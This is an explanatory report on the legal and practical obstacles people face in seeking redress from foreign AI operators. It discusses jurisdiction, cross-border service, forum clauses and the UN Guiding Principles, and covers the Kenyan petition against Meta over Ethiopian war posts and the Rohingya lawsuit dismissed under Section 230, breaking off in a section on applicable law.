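# Access to redress for people harmed by AI systems run from abroad

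## What redress is and why a foreign operator makes it harder

Redress is any response to a harm that has already happened, whether it stops the harm, repairs it, compensates for it or prevents it from happening again. People harmed by artificial intelligence (AI) often have to seek redress from a company in another country. A small number of firms build the best-known chatbots, image generators, face-recognition services and recommender systems (software that chooses and ranks what each user sees), and they offer them across borders. An AI system's operator is the company that runs it and can change it. Many operators have no office, staff or assets in the countries where the people affected by their systems live.

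Edwards and Cram (2026), in *A People-Centered Justice Approach to Implementing AI Governance*, found no internationally coordinated way to seek redress for AI harms, which leaves complaints to each country's courts, regulators, ombudsmen and legal aid providers. They also cite an estimate that 5.1 billion people lack meaningful access to justice. Many of these people live in low-resource jurisdictions, where claimants, lawyers, courts and regulators have little money or technical capacity to pursue a foreign company.

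A case from India illustrates the problem. In May 2026, Ahmedabad police arrested a 27-year-old man in Delhi. According to NDTV, after a woman refused his friendship request, he allegedly used easily accessible AI tools to turn photographs of her and her mother into more than 100 nude images, which he posted on several platforms. IANS's *Over 100 AI-morphed photos, fake IDs* reported ten fake accounts. In October, Sankpal's *AI Deepfake Crime* (2026) traced the free tool to an international network run from China and Hong Kong.

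Indian police could reach a man in Delhi, but his arrest does not stop a foreign operator from serving other customers. If the woman wanted the operator to delete her photographs, pay her or block such images in future, she would first have to learn that an AI system was involved, identify its operator and find a body with power over that operator. She would then have to deliver legal papers to the operator, settle which country's law applies, prove cause and damage, pay for the whole process and collect any money awarded.

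### The steps from harm to a collected remedy

People harmed by an AI system may not know that one was involved. Someone who finds a nude picture of herself that no camera took can guess that software made it, but a job applicant rejected without explanation may never suspect that a hiring tool was responsible. Some operators also hide what their software does. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026), a summary of a WIRED investigation, more than 400 connected apps and domains posed as everyday services, such as language lessons and workout coaches, but loaded a generator of sexual deepfakes under certain conditions. Each app contacted a server that determined whether to show the explicit version. One apparent trigger was arriving through a particular advertisement on Facebook or Instagram, so a police officer who downloaded the same app without following the advertisement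 might see only the harmless version.

People harmed by an app may know its name but not who runs it. In a federal lawsuit in New Jersey, a 17-year-old alleges that a classmate used a tool called ClothOff to turn an Instagram photograph of her into a synthetic nude. According to the news site Indicator, she names a company registered in the British Virgin Islands and two siblings in Minsk, Belarus, whom journalists at The Guardian had linked to the service. Few people have a newspaper investigation to draw on. If the operator had a local subsidiary, claimants could at least find its address and directors in the national company register.

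A harmed person may also have to choose which of several companies to pursue. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) studies AI supply chains, in which one firm supplies the model, another the data and a third the product that people use. The product firm can blame the model, and the model's maker can blame how the product firm integrated it. Harmed people may then go from one support desk to the next without result. The operator is the most useful firm to pursue because it can change the system, but a claimant outside the chain may be unable to tell which firm is the operator.

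The next issue is jurisdiction, a court's or regulator's legal power to decide a case against a given party. A company with a local office is usually subject to local jurisdiction. If the company has no local office, the claimant has to show another link, commonly that the harm occurred in the country or that the company directed its service at people there. Countries differ in the links they accept. An operator can contest jurisdiction alone, which may delay any discussion of the harm for a long time.

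A forum clause, a term in a user agreement that sets which courts must hear disputes, can make redress harder still. A large operator will normally choose courts close to home. The woman in Ahmedabad was not the tool's customer, so a clause in its terms would be hard to enforce against her. It would be easier to enforce against somebody harmed by a chatbot or social network on which she has an account. A claimant shut out of her own country's courts can try those of the operator's country, but they may turn her away too. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), standards that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June of that year, include among the legal barriers to a remedy the situation where claimants face a denial of justice where the harm happened and cannot get into the courts of the company's home state, whatever the merits of the claim.

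People can also seek redress outside the courts. A data-protection authority, the public body that enforces a country's law on personal data, hears complaints under that law. An ombudsman-type body reviews individual complaints, usually for free. These routes spare the claimant much of the expense of suing, but a regulator also needs jurisdiction and some way to make a foreign company comply.

If the claimant goes to court, the defendant must receive the papers. This can take just a morning if the defendant has a local office. If it doesn't, the claimant needs service abroad, which is formal delivery to a defendant in another country and often requires the court's permission. The main instrument for this is a 1965 treaty. Under the text reproduced in vLex's *Convention on the service abroad of judicial and extrajudicial documents*, each member state designates a central authority to receive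 requests for service from the others.

Many countries, including most in Africa, are not parties to the treaty. The *Status table* of HCCH, the intergovernmental organisation responsible for the treaty, listed 84 parties when updated in March 2024, of which only six were African: Botswana, Egypt, Malawi, Morocco, Seychelles and Tunisia. Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana, Ethiopia and South Africa were not listed. Claimants in those countries must instead use diplomatic channels, other agreements or whatever methods the two legal systems allow. Article 1 also excludes any case where the defendant's address is unknown. India and China are both parties, so a claimant in Ahmedabad could use the treaty against a company in China, but only if she had found its address.

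Membership does not guarantee delivery either. The United States and Belarus have both joined, yet Indicator still considered the defendants' location the likely main obstacle in the ClothOff suit. Public authorities have the same problem. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of a group of "nudifier" websites, which make nude images from ordinary photographs. He told Indicator that eight defendants had received the papers and two of them had settled, while his office was still trying to serve another. A private claimant in a low-resource jurisdiction, without a public legal department, would probably have stopped much earlier.

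Applicable law is the law a court uses to decide who owes what. It is separate from jurisdiction, and a court sometimes applies the law of another country. Which country's law applies can decide the outcome. For example, Section 230, a US statute, protects online services from liability as publishers of content supplied by others, whereas many other countries protect a service only if it meets certain conditions, such as removing unlawful material after notice. A claimant who relies on foreign law may also have to pay an expert to explain it to the judge.

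The law is less settled where the AI system wrote the harmful words. TechCentral's *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (2026) reported a judgment that held Google responsible for such output. Google said it would challenge the judgment, arguing that most of its summaries are accurate and that the case concerned isolated errors. A year earlier, a court in the US state of Georgia had ruled for OpenAI in a dispute over a false statement by its chatbot, ChatGPT. The two cases involved different products and different facts, so the law alone does not explain the different results.

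The Georgia case is more useful for understanding what a claimant must prove. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a legal complaint accused him of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. According to *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), by the Taiwanese outlet 報新聞, the court ruled against him in May 2025 because the journalist had not believed the statement, an ordinary reader in the journalist's position would not have taken it as fact, and Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or proved any damage. Businesses may find it easier to quantify their losses. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, claimed $24.7 million over a Google AI summary, although no court had ruled on the substance of that claim by mid-November 2026.

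Causation can be even harder to prove. Hopkins and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that uses one company's software to transcribe doctors' speech and another's to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An update improves the transcription overall but makes it worse at a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. This skews the sepsis estimates, and doctors respond too slowly to some high-risk patients. A patient's family would see only the late treatment. To find the cause, they would need version histories and test results from companies they may never have heard of, and a court can more easily compel a company to produce these records if it is within the court's reach.

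All of this costs money before a claimant receives any. Principle 26 of the United Nations text, which concerns national courts, lists three practical barriers that directly affect claims against foreign operators: costs higher than needed to deter weak cases, difficulty in finding a lawyer, and too few ways of combining claims. Claims can be combined in a collective action, in which a representative claimant or an organisation brings one lawsuit for many affected people. Where a country does not allow collective actions, a modest harm to each of 10,000 people can leave them all with claims too small for any lawyer to take.

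A claimant who wins in court must still collect the money. A court can order the seizure of a local bank account, but if the operator has no assets in the country, the claimant must ask courts where it does have assets to recognise the judgment. Chiu expected default judgments, which courts give against defendants who do not respond, against at least three companies. A defendant that ignored the lawsuit may well ignore the judgment too. This is one reason to press the technology firms that facilitate the trade, as Chiu did when he told Indicator that they should do more. Bot Mutiny recounted that Apple removed 19 disguised apps after the WIRED investigation into them. The removal cut off a means of distribution without requiring anyone to serve papers on the operator, but it did not compensate anyone.

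### Four kinds of redress

The woman in Ahmedabad could want quite different things from the same operator. Hopkins and colleagues sort responses to harm into four kinds:

- recourse, in which the responsible party or the harmed person halts the harm
- repair, in which someone corrects the harm, with the aim of returning the person to her earlier position
- reparation, which is compensation
- prevention, which means acting before a harm occurs. For somebody already harmed, this amounts to stopping it from happening again.

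In her case, recourse would mean taking the pictures down. Repair would also include tracking down copies and telling people who saw the pictures that they were fake. Reparation would be money. Prevention would require the operator to make the tool refuse to undress people in photographs. She could get one of these without the others. For example, a platform may delete a picture within an hour while the generator remains unchanged.

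Hopkins and colleagues add two conditions for any of the four. "Consensus" means that the necessary parties agree to the remedy or that somebody effectively compels them to accept it. "Achievability" means that the remedy is physically, technically and legally possible. The distinction helps show why a remedy fails. An operator in Minsk could probably block a type of image with modest effort, so the missing condition is consensus, and a court that cannot reach the operator has little means of forcing it to comply. Retrieving every copy of a picture that strangers have saved may not be achievable even for a willing company.

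### Principle 31 and complaints outside the courts

Since lawsuits are so demanding, many people will depend on a regulator, an ombudsman or the company's own complaint form. Principle 31 of the United Nations text sets out what makes such a non-judicial grievance mechanism effective. It should be:

- legitimate: the people it serves trust it, and someone answers for the fair conduct of the process
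- accessible: people know that it exists and get help with barriers such as language, literacy, cost, distance and fear of reprisal
- predictable: the procedure is public, with a rough time for each stage and clarity about the possible outcomes
- equitable: complainants can obtain the information, advice and expertise they need to take part on fair terms
- transparent: the parties hear how the case is going, and outsiders can see how the mechanism performs
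- rights-compatible: outcomes accord with internationally recognised human rights
- a source of continuous learning: lessons from complaints improve the mechanism and prevent later harm
- based on engagement and dialogue: the company consults likely users on the design and looks for agreed solutions.

The first seven criteria apply to both public and private mechanisms. The eighth applies only to those that companies help to run because, according to the commentary, a company cannot legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also decide the outcome alone. If a dispute needs a ruling, an independent third party should give it.

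B-Tech, the UN human rights office's project on technology companies, considers the eight criteria a useful framework for that sector. However, a later United Nations report pointed out that the Guiding Principles set criteria for mechanisms but do not explain what counts as an effective remedy. A company could offer a well-translated complaint form and reply promptly and courteously, yet still leave most complainants with nothing. Oxfam (2026) found that many company systems are still driven by compliance and ineffective at providing remedy.

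### Individual fixes and system fixes

An individual fix is a correction that helps one complainant. A woman suing xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, says she posted a photograph of herself fully clothed and found the next day that Grok had turned it into a revealing bikini picture on the social network X. According to her complaint, as described in Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, the image stayed visible for three days, and she missed work while trying to get the post removed. Removing the post would be an individual fix, because it would help her but not the next person whose photograph a user gave to Grok.

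A system fix changes the model, its safeguards or its ranking rules for everyone exposed to them. Chatham House, a British policy institute, describes an early example from Finland. A lender refused one applicant credit based on statistics about other people, using gender, first language, age and residential area rather than the applicant's own credit record. In March 2018 the country's non-discrimination tribunal found the decision discriminatory and prohibited the lender from using the method. One person's complaint therefore protected later applicants to that lender. This worked because the tribunal had power over the lender, and a person harmed by a foreign operator may have no tribunal with such power over it.

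Chatham House also warns that systems built on individual complaints tend to handle serious harm to a few people better than harm spread over many. AI systems can easily cause the second kind of harm. A company may settle a thousand complaints one at a time without asking why they keep coming, although under Principle 29 of the United Nations text, it should look for patterns in them and adapt its practices. Complaints become a feedback signal when information or pressure from harmed people reaches the operator and leads it to change the system.

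### Five questions for every case

Cases from different countries and before different bodies become easier to compare with the same five questions:

1. Who could file? Some routes are open only to account holders, residents or approved organisations.
2. What did it cost, and who helped? A free complaint may still depend on a charity's lawyers or a journalist's research.
3. How long did it take? Three days can be far too long for an intimate image, while a lawsuit may spend years on jurisdiction alone.
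4. What did the claimant obtain? A ruling that a case may proceed is progress, but it removes no image and pays no money.
5. Did the system change? The answer requires evidence about the system's behaviour before and after, since an operator may announce a safeguard that fails in use, or change a model for reasons unrelated to the complaint.

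## Suing in a local court: Kenya and Facebook's recommendations during the Ethiopian war

A claimant who sues locally avoids the cost of a distant court but must first convince local judges that they have power over a foreign company. Two Ethiopians, Abrham Meareg and Fisseha Tekle, and a Kenyan legal organisation, the Katiba Institute, have been trying to convince judges in Nairobi since 14 December 2022. They are suing Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, over posts that circulated during the 2020–2022 war between Ethiopia's government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF). Abrham holds the company responsible for the murder of his father, Professor Meareg Amare.

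Almost four years later, no court has heard the evidence. The High Court has decided only that the case may continue, and Meta has appealed against that decision.

### The posts, the reports and the killing

No court has tested the following account from *Constitutional Petition* (Meareg and Tekle, 2022). Professor Meareg taught chemistry at Bahir Dar University, in Ethiopia's Amhara region, and was not politically active. On 9 October 2021, a Facebook page called "BDU Staff", with 50,000 followers, posted his photograph, identified him as Tigrayan and accused him of abuses at the university. One commenter asked why nobody had sucked his blood yet. The next day, the page accused him of stealing money and helping the TPLF dig trenches, and named the small neighbourhood where his house was.

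The professor asked the police whether anyone had complained about him. They said they were not looking for him, and he went back to work.

Abrham saw the 9 October post on 14 October and reported it several times with Facebook's reporting tool, but heard nothing back. On 3 November, men on motorbikes followed his father home. Attackers in Amhara special forces uniforms shot the professor twice outside his gate. They called him "junta", a label commenters had also used, and stopped the neighbours from helping him. He died seven hours later, about 300 metres from a hospital.

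Eight days later Facebook told Abrham that it had removed the 9 October post for breaking its rules. He looked and found the post still online. It was still there on 2 December 2022, as his lawyers prepared the petition. Facebook took down the 10 October post only after the killing. When Abrham asked it to remove the whole page in March 2022, the company refused within two hours and advised him to block the page if he did not want to see it.

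Tekle's claim has a connection to Kenya that the professor's murder lacks, because he read hateful posts about himself there. He works for Amnesty International in Nairobi and has documented abuses in Ethiopia. He counts more than 30 such posts between May 2020 and February 2021, many of them falsely linking him to the TPLF, and says he cannot safely visit his family in Ethiopia.

### Ranking and moderation

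The petitioners' complaint about ranking starts with a 2018 change that made Facebook's recommender system favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning posts it predicted would draw comments, reshares and other reactions. The petitioners argue that incitement draws these reactions, so the system shows it to more people. They allege that Meta knew this and rejected possible adjustments because these would have reduced its revenue.

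They complain that Meta employed too few moderators who could read what Ethiopians were posting. In *Facebook Posts 'Led To My Dad's Murder'* (Goldberg, 2026), Martha Dark, co-executive director of Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports the case, says that Facebook had about 25 moderators for Ethiopia at the time and that they covered three of the country's 86 languages.

The petitioners also say that Meta did not take all the steps for Ethiopia that it took for the United States and Myanmar, and that this difference is discrimination under Kenya's constitution. Within hours of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Meta deployed emergency measures called "Break the Glass", which quickly remove or mute dangerous posts and limit their spread. It also reduced the distribution of highly viral posts in Myanmar during conflict there.

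The moderation claim looks easier to prove. Facebook accepted that the 9 October post broke its rules, and it had 20 days to act between Abrham's first report and the murder. The ranking claim requires evidence that Meta mostly holds. The petition lists 11 shares, 135 likes and 40 comments on the post, but these figures do not show how many people saw it because Facebook recommended it rather than because they followed the page, or whether the killers saw it. Abrham told Goldberg that the perpetrators had quoted what they read on Facebook to defend what they did, which would help to prove causation if a witness could confirm it in court.

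Internal Facebook documents may help show the ranking system's general effects. Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked a large collection of them and told the US Senate in October 2021 that the company's algorithms were "literally fanning ethnic violence". A court would still need records about these particular posts to connect the ranking system to this death.

### Why the petitioners sued in Kenya

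Meta had hired a contractor, Sama, to run its first content-review centre in sub-Saharan Africa, which was in Nairobi. In Foxglove's *2nd Petitioners Supporting Affidavit* (2022), Tekle named ten languages that reviewers there handled, including Amharic, Tigrinya and Oromo. The petitioners infer that a reviewer in Nairobi received Abrham's reports, and that the decision to leave the post online was therefore made in Kenya.

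The petitioners also had practical reasons for suing in Kenya. Amnesty International's *Kenya* (2024) mentions Tekle's residence there, the danger he would face in Ethiopia and the country's many Facebook users. Kenya's constitution made it easy to file. Article 22 allows any person to bring a claim about violated rights, and the petitioners argue that this includes foreigners such as Abrham, who lives in Minnesota and has applied for asylum there. Organisations can sue in the public interest, so the Katiba Institute did not need to have been harmed itself.

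Article 22 does not cover legal fees. Nzili & Sumbi Advocates, a Kenyan firm, represents the two men, and the lawyer Mercy Mutemi led the case there. The Katiba Institute has its own counsel. Foxglove, a non-profit, told readers in *Court says our case challenging Facebook's algorithm spreading death and hate speech* that it could not support such cases without their donations. Other organisations supplied evidence and arguments. For example, Global Witness, a campaign group, worked with Foxglove and the researcher Dagim Afework Mekonnen to examine how Facebook failed to detect hate speech in Amharic.

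The petitioners needed both a Kenyan advocate, who could appear in a Kenyan court, and a foreign charity, which could help keep the work going for years. A claimant with neither could rely on the same article of the constitution and still not get past the first dispute over jurisdiction.

### Delivering the papers and answering Meta's objections

Because Kenya was not a party to the 1965 treaty on serving court documents abroad, the petitioners relied on Kenya's civil procedure rules. According to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, the court could not establish a location for Meta in Kenya and in April 2023 allowed the petitioners to serve it in California. This took about four months. It worked because Meta has a known address and hires lawyers when sued. The operator of an anonymous "nudifier" site may not have a known address or hire lawyers.

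Meta applied in September 2023 to have the petition struck out, which would have ended the case without a trial. The High Court of Kenya's *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025) sets out Meta's reasons. Meta is a Delaware company and said it had no employees or infrastructure in Kenya. Its contractor had stopped reviewing content there in March 2023. The events happened in Ethiopia, where both men had created their Facebook accounts. Meta therefore argued that Kenya's constitution did not apply and that a Kenyan court could not enforce the changes to ranking and moderation that the petitioners wanted.

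Meta also relied on its forum clause, which requires users to bring disputes in a federal court in the Northern District of California or a state court in San Mateo County. It combined this with the doctrine of constitutional avoidance, under which judges should not decide a constitutional question if they can settle the dispute on another basis. Meta argued that the case was a contract dispute between a company and its users, disguised as a constitutional case.

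The petitioners replied that they were suing Meta for violating the right to life and other constitutional rights, not over the contract, and argued that only Kenya's High Court could rule on those rights. A user agreement is also poorly suited to this kind of harm. According to the petition, the professor never had a social media account, so he had never agreed to sue in California.

Meta's objections deserve some weight, because a company that could be sued under the constitution of every country where somebody reads a post would have to satisfy many inconsistent laws at once. Global Witness' *Africa*, an article by one of its lawyers, concedes that multinational companies commonly dispute jurisdiction. But the group also looked for claims about content moderation brought against Meta outside the United States and Ireland over three years, and found none in which Meta had accepted the local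 court's jurisdiction without a challenge. Global Witness is not neutral, since it is an interested party in the Kenyan case.

Moving the case to California would also change the law that applied. In *M.P. v Meta*, a 2025 case, the child of a man murdered in a Charleston church in 2015 argued that Facebook had promoted material that radicalised the killer. A US appeals court rejected the claim mainly because of Section 230, holding that a platform keeps its protection when it ranks or recommends harmful content. Abrham makes a very similar claim about ranking, so enforcing the forum clause could decide the outcome of his case.

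### What the High Court decided in April 2025

Justice L. N. Mugambi rejected Meta's application on 3 April 2025. Kenyan judges strike out a claim only when it is plainly hopeless, and he found that Meta's objections depended on disputed facts, which he left for a trial. For instance, Meta said it had no presence in the country, while the Law Society of Kenya, another interested party, said the company had a registered office in Nairobi.

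The review centre mattered because it gave the judge conduct inside Kenya to examine. He described the petition as raising concerns about what "content moderators based in Kenya" may have done or failed to do, with possible effects on human rights beyond the country. On that reading, the court would be judging decisions made in Nairobi, even if they led to a death in Bahir Dar. He held that the High Court could consider such a claim under its power to decide whether someone has violated a constitutional right, and that constitutional avoidance did not remove this power. He did not separately analyse whether the forum clause bound the two men as Facebook users.

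Mugambi left part of the jurisdiction question to a larger bench, although news reports generally described his decision as a ruling that Kenya has jurisdiction over Meta. He certified that the petition raised substantial questions of law and sent it to the Chief Justice, who would appoint at least three judges to hear it. One of the questions Mugambi listed for them was the court's jurisdiction over digital decisions made in Kenya that affect rights in other countries, so they could still limit how far Kenyan law reaches. He made no finding on whether Facebook promoted the posts, whether reviewers in Nairobi saw Abrham's reports or whether either led to the murder.

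### Operators with nobody in the country

The ruling offers a claimant much less help against most companies that offer chatbots or image generators in Kenya, because they could say that nobody there reviews what their systems produce. The petitioners also argued that Facebook is connected to Kenya because it recommends posts to people there, sells advertising aimed at them and pays tax on its business, but Mugambi did not rest his decision on any of these. If a company has Kenyan users but no reviewers, advertising sales or contractors in Kenya, a claimant would have to argue that delivering harmful output to people in the country is enough for a Kenyan court to hear the case. Tekle's half of the petition raises that argument, and a decision on it would probably matter more to people harmed by other AI systems than a decision about the Nairobi centre.

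The connection can also disappear. The petitioners stressed that the review centre was operating when the posts went up, but Sama stopped the work three months after they filed, so someone harmed by a Facebook post in 2026 could not point to the same office. Placing reviewers near users also makes an operator easier to sue, which gives it a reason not to do so, even though local reviewers who understand the language are among the things harmed people most often ask for.

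### The moderators' cases

Meta had already lost on jurisdiction in two labour cases. Daniel Motaung, a South African who had reviewed Facebook content for Sama, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay and poor mental health support. In February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from the case at that stage. Nothias reports that Gakeri was partly persuaded by the argument that Meta offers its products in Kenya and earns advertising revenue there, a broader basis for jurisdiction than the review centre. Motaung still did not get permission to serve Meta abroad until January 2024, 20 months after filing.

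About 185 other moderators sued in March 2023, after Meta decided to close the centre. They alleged that they had been unfairly dismissed and that Meta had told its next contractor not to hire them. A judge held that Meta was their true employer, partly because they worked in Facebook's own software. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's attempt to stop the cases. Nothias's post mistakenly calls the Ethiopian petition *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms*, which is the name of the moderators' lawsuit. The petition's correct name is *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC*.

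These decisions made it harder for Meta to claim that Kenyan courts had no power over a company registered abroad. They do not settle the Ethiopian case, since the moderators lived, worked and suffered their alleged injuries in Kenya. The moderators' cases also show how long such suits can take. In June 2023 the moderators won interim orders covering their pay and psychological care, but mediation failed later that year, and the court declined to hold Meta in contempt. Capital News' *Kenya* (2026) reported in February, about 17 months after the appeal judgment, that a judge had again postponed rulings in the two cases, delaying a trial.

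### What the petitioners want

The petitioners want Meta to change Facebook as well as pay compensation. According to Foxglove's *The case Meta has fought tooth and nail to stop*, they want the court to order Meta, among other things, to stop promoting viral hate, demote incitement to violence and hire enough moderators in the relevant languages. K24 Digital reported at the time of filing that they wanted more moderation staff in Nairobi and emergency steps to demote violent content. Abrham also wants a public apology for his father's death.

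Published figures for the compensation sought differ. In the copy of the petition on Foxglove's website, the petitioners ask for 250 billion Kenyan shillings for a victims' fund and another 50 billion for Facebook users in Kenya who saw sponsored posts containing incitement or hate speech, a total of 300 billion. Their press statement, quoted by K24 Digital, gave 200 billion and 50 billion, or about $1.6 billion and $400 million. At the same exchange rate, the petition's total would be about $2.4 billion. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025), whose reporting the petitioners cite, put the two funds at £1.8 billion. The case number is blank in the copy of the petition, so it may be a draft, and somebody may have mistaken the combined 250 billion for the amount of the main fund.

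In either version, Meta would deposit the money within 14 days of judgment and the court would decide what each victim should get, so the money would not go straight to the petitioners. The funds are an alternative to an ordinary hearing on damages. The victims' fund would be open to people who reported dangerous posts to Facebook and suffered because it left them up, provided that the Nairobi centre was responsible for their content. That could include many Ethiopians who could never afford a case of their own.

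The petitioners might struggle to collect any money the court awarded. Meta says it has no infrastructure in Kenya, and if it refused to pay, they might need an American court to recognise the Kenyan judgment. An order to change the ranking system would depend even more on Meta's cooperation, because the people who can change it do not work in Nairobi.

### The appeal, the new evidence and the government

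As soon as Mugambi ruled, Meta's lawyers asked for permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International's *Kenya* (2025). In October 2026 Dark told Goldberg that the Court of Appeal could decide any day. The High Court case continued in the meantime. Gathimba (2026) wrote in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that a hearing on 12 November would deal with Meta's objections to new evidence the petitioners wanted to add. As of early December, no reports of the outcome appear to have been published. If the Court of Appeal accepts Meta's argument, the new evidence may have no bearing on the case.

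When Mugambi rejected Meta's application, he ordered "costs in the cause", which normally means that whoever wins the whole case recovers the costs of this stage too. The petitioners and their supporters therefore have to keep paying for the case, even though they won this stage.

Gathimba, a commentator, believes that Kenya's government has effectively taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs. The government is not a party to the petition, and not all Kenyan public bodies share that interest. The National Cohesion and Integration Commission, a statutory body that works against ethnic discrimination, is an interested party, and the Katiba Institute's lawyer told the court that the commission had raised concerns about Meta's failure to moderate harmful content. The government's position still matters to anyone considering a similar claim, because the review centres that gave Kenya's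 courts jurisdiction over Meta also give a country that competes for them a reason to protect the companies that bring them.

### Changes to Facebook in Ethiopia

Meta has defended its record outside court. In an earlier statement quoted by Goldberg, it said that it employs people with local knowledge, that it keeps improving its ability to catch harmful posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya, and that Ethiopia is a high priority although fewer than 10 per cent of Ethiopians use Facebook. Meta has also said that it invested heavily in moderation, according to Reuters' *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence*. The petitioners themselves say that "not all" of Meta's emergency measures were in place for Kenya and Ethiopia, so some may have been.

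It is hard to credit the lawsuit with any of this, because Meta's statement contains no dates or figures for comparing Facebook in Ethiopia before and after December 2022. Others, including Haugen and Meta's own Oversight Board, were also pressing the company over the war. The Board had published a decision on Ethiopia a year before the petition. The clearest change after the filing was the end of Sama's work in Nairobi, but Motaung had sued over conditions there seven months earlier, and closing a review centre does not show that moderation improved.

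In January 2025 Meta went against what the petitioners want by saying that it would stop scanning proactively for hate speech and would review such posts only after users reported them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay $18 billion and change some features in a settlement with 29 US states over harm to young people. But الكرمي (2026) pointed out in *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world* that the new limits mainly concern American minors and are unlikely to change what people see in a war zone.

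The truce in Tigray has collapsed, according to Gathimba. If the January 2025 policy still applies there, Facebook will depend on users to report hate speech about the renewed fighting. When Abrham reported hate speech in October 2021, he waited four weeks for an answer.

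## Suing in the company's home country: Rohingya refugees against Meta

Claimants who sue an operator in its home country avoid most of the disputes that have delayed the Ethiopian petition in Nairobi. Meta has its headquarters in California, so it cannot plausibly deny that courts there have power over it. Delivering the court papers is simple, and a claimant who wins can collect from the company's assets in the country without asking foreign courts to recognise the judgment.

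American procedure also helps claimants with little money. In discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents, they can demand internal records that a company would not choose to publish. Many American lawyers work for a contingency fee, a share of the money the client wins, and a claimant who loses does not usually have to pay the company's lawyers. A good firm can therefore be willing to take a large enough claim even if the client has no money.

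In 2021, a refugee from Myanmar's Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority, sued Meta in a California state court under the name Jane Doe. She had fled after the military detained her father, according to MediaPost's *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations*. A second anonymous woman later joined the case, which their lawyers filed as a class action seeking at least $150 billion. The proposed class covered only Rohingya who had settled in the United States, so most refugees, who live in camps in Bangladesh, would have received nothing directly.

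Meta moved the case to a federal court, which ruled against the women without testing the evidence. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, did the same on 28 April 2026 in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026).

### What the refugees say Meta did

Facebook arrived in Myanmar in 2011. The refugees allege that Meta arranged for telecommunications companies to sell phones with Facebook already installed, which gave tens of millions of people access. People could post in Burmese, but the tool for reporting a post was only in English. The refugees also say that Meta employed too few moderators competent to review what people in Myanmar posted.

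The refugees' main complaint is similar to the one in the Ethiopian case. They say an algorithm Facebook introduced in 2009 promoted posts that drew reactions. They add that the resulting likes and comments encouraged people to write more hateful posts. Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the court's opinion, illustrated this with an imaginary user who posts a recipe for a Rohingya fish curry and then a false claim that the Rohingya are plotting against Buddhists. Angry readers comment on the false claim, Facebook shows it to more people, and the user learns to post conspiracy theories instead of recipes.

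In November 2026 the United Nations' top court ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in a 2017 military operation, according to CBS News' *Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya, U.N. top court rules*. The court hears only disputes between states, so its judgment does not bind Meta. The refugees would still have to prove that Facebook contributed to the violence.

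### The two-year time limit

The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, first dismissed the complaint but allowed the refugees to amend it. They added claims that Meta had designed Facebook negligently and had aided other people's wrongs. She then dismissed the amended complaint permanently because they had sued after the two-year time limit. The military operation had taken place about four years before the first complaint.

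Time limits protect defendants from claims so old that witnesses have forgotten what happened, but two years is very short for someone who has fled a genocide. She has to find safety, learn that a recommender system may have played a part, and find a lawyer in a country she may never have visited. California law can delay the start of the period until a claimant has reason to suspect the cause of her injury, so publicity about the cause can count against her. About three years before the lawsuit, a report that Facebook commissioned concluded that the company had not done enough to stop people inciting violence in Myanmar. The report helps show that Meta was at fault, but makes it harder to argue that nobody could have sued sooner. The Ethiopian petitioners, who had the support of Kenyan and British organisations, filed 13 months after the murder.

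The Ninth Circuit decided the appeal under Section 230, which Gonzalez Rogers had not considered, and did not say whether she was right about the time limit. Eric Goldman, an American law professor who has long defended the statute, objects to this in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*. He points out that the judges could have ruled on the time limit or sent the case back for her to consider Section 230 first. Instead, he says, they asked the parties for extra written arguments on the statute and then applied it without her analysis.

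### Why ranking counted as publishing

Under the Ninth Circuit's three-part test, Section 230 protects a company if it provides an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of information, and someone else provided that information. Both sides agreed that Facebook was such a service, so they disputed the other two parts.

The refugees tried to avoid the second part by arguing that Facebook was a defectively designed product and that Meta should not have built a service that boosted incitement. The court considered what Meta would have had to do differently, regardless of how the claim was labelled. In its view, the alleged defect was how Facebook promoted some users' posts over others, and earlier decisions had already held that "matching users with content is publishing conduct". One of them, *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), concerned a website that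 used machine learning to recommend content based on users' posts.

Courts do allow some design claims to proceed. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the same appeals court allowed one over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous driving. The danger came from the filter itself, whereas the refugees' injuries depended on what other people had written.

On the third part, a company loses its protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. The court found that Meta had not done so, because it gave people something like a blank text box and did not tell them to post calls for violence. The refugees had not plausibly alleged that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from any other posts that drew a reaction. The system's generality was therefore a defence. The refugees would have had a better case if Meta had programmed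 Facebook to favour hatred of the Rohingya, but a system that favours anything people react to can do the same damage without anyone at the company choosing it.

### Why the court did not apply Myanmar's law

The refugees also argued that the court should apply Myanmar's law on the liability of online services, which has no equivalent of Section 230. California courts decide which country's law to apply by asking whether the two laws differ, whether each country has a real interest in applying its own, and, if so, which country's interest would be harmed more if the court applied the other country's law.

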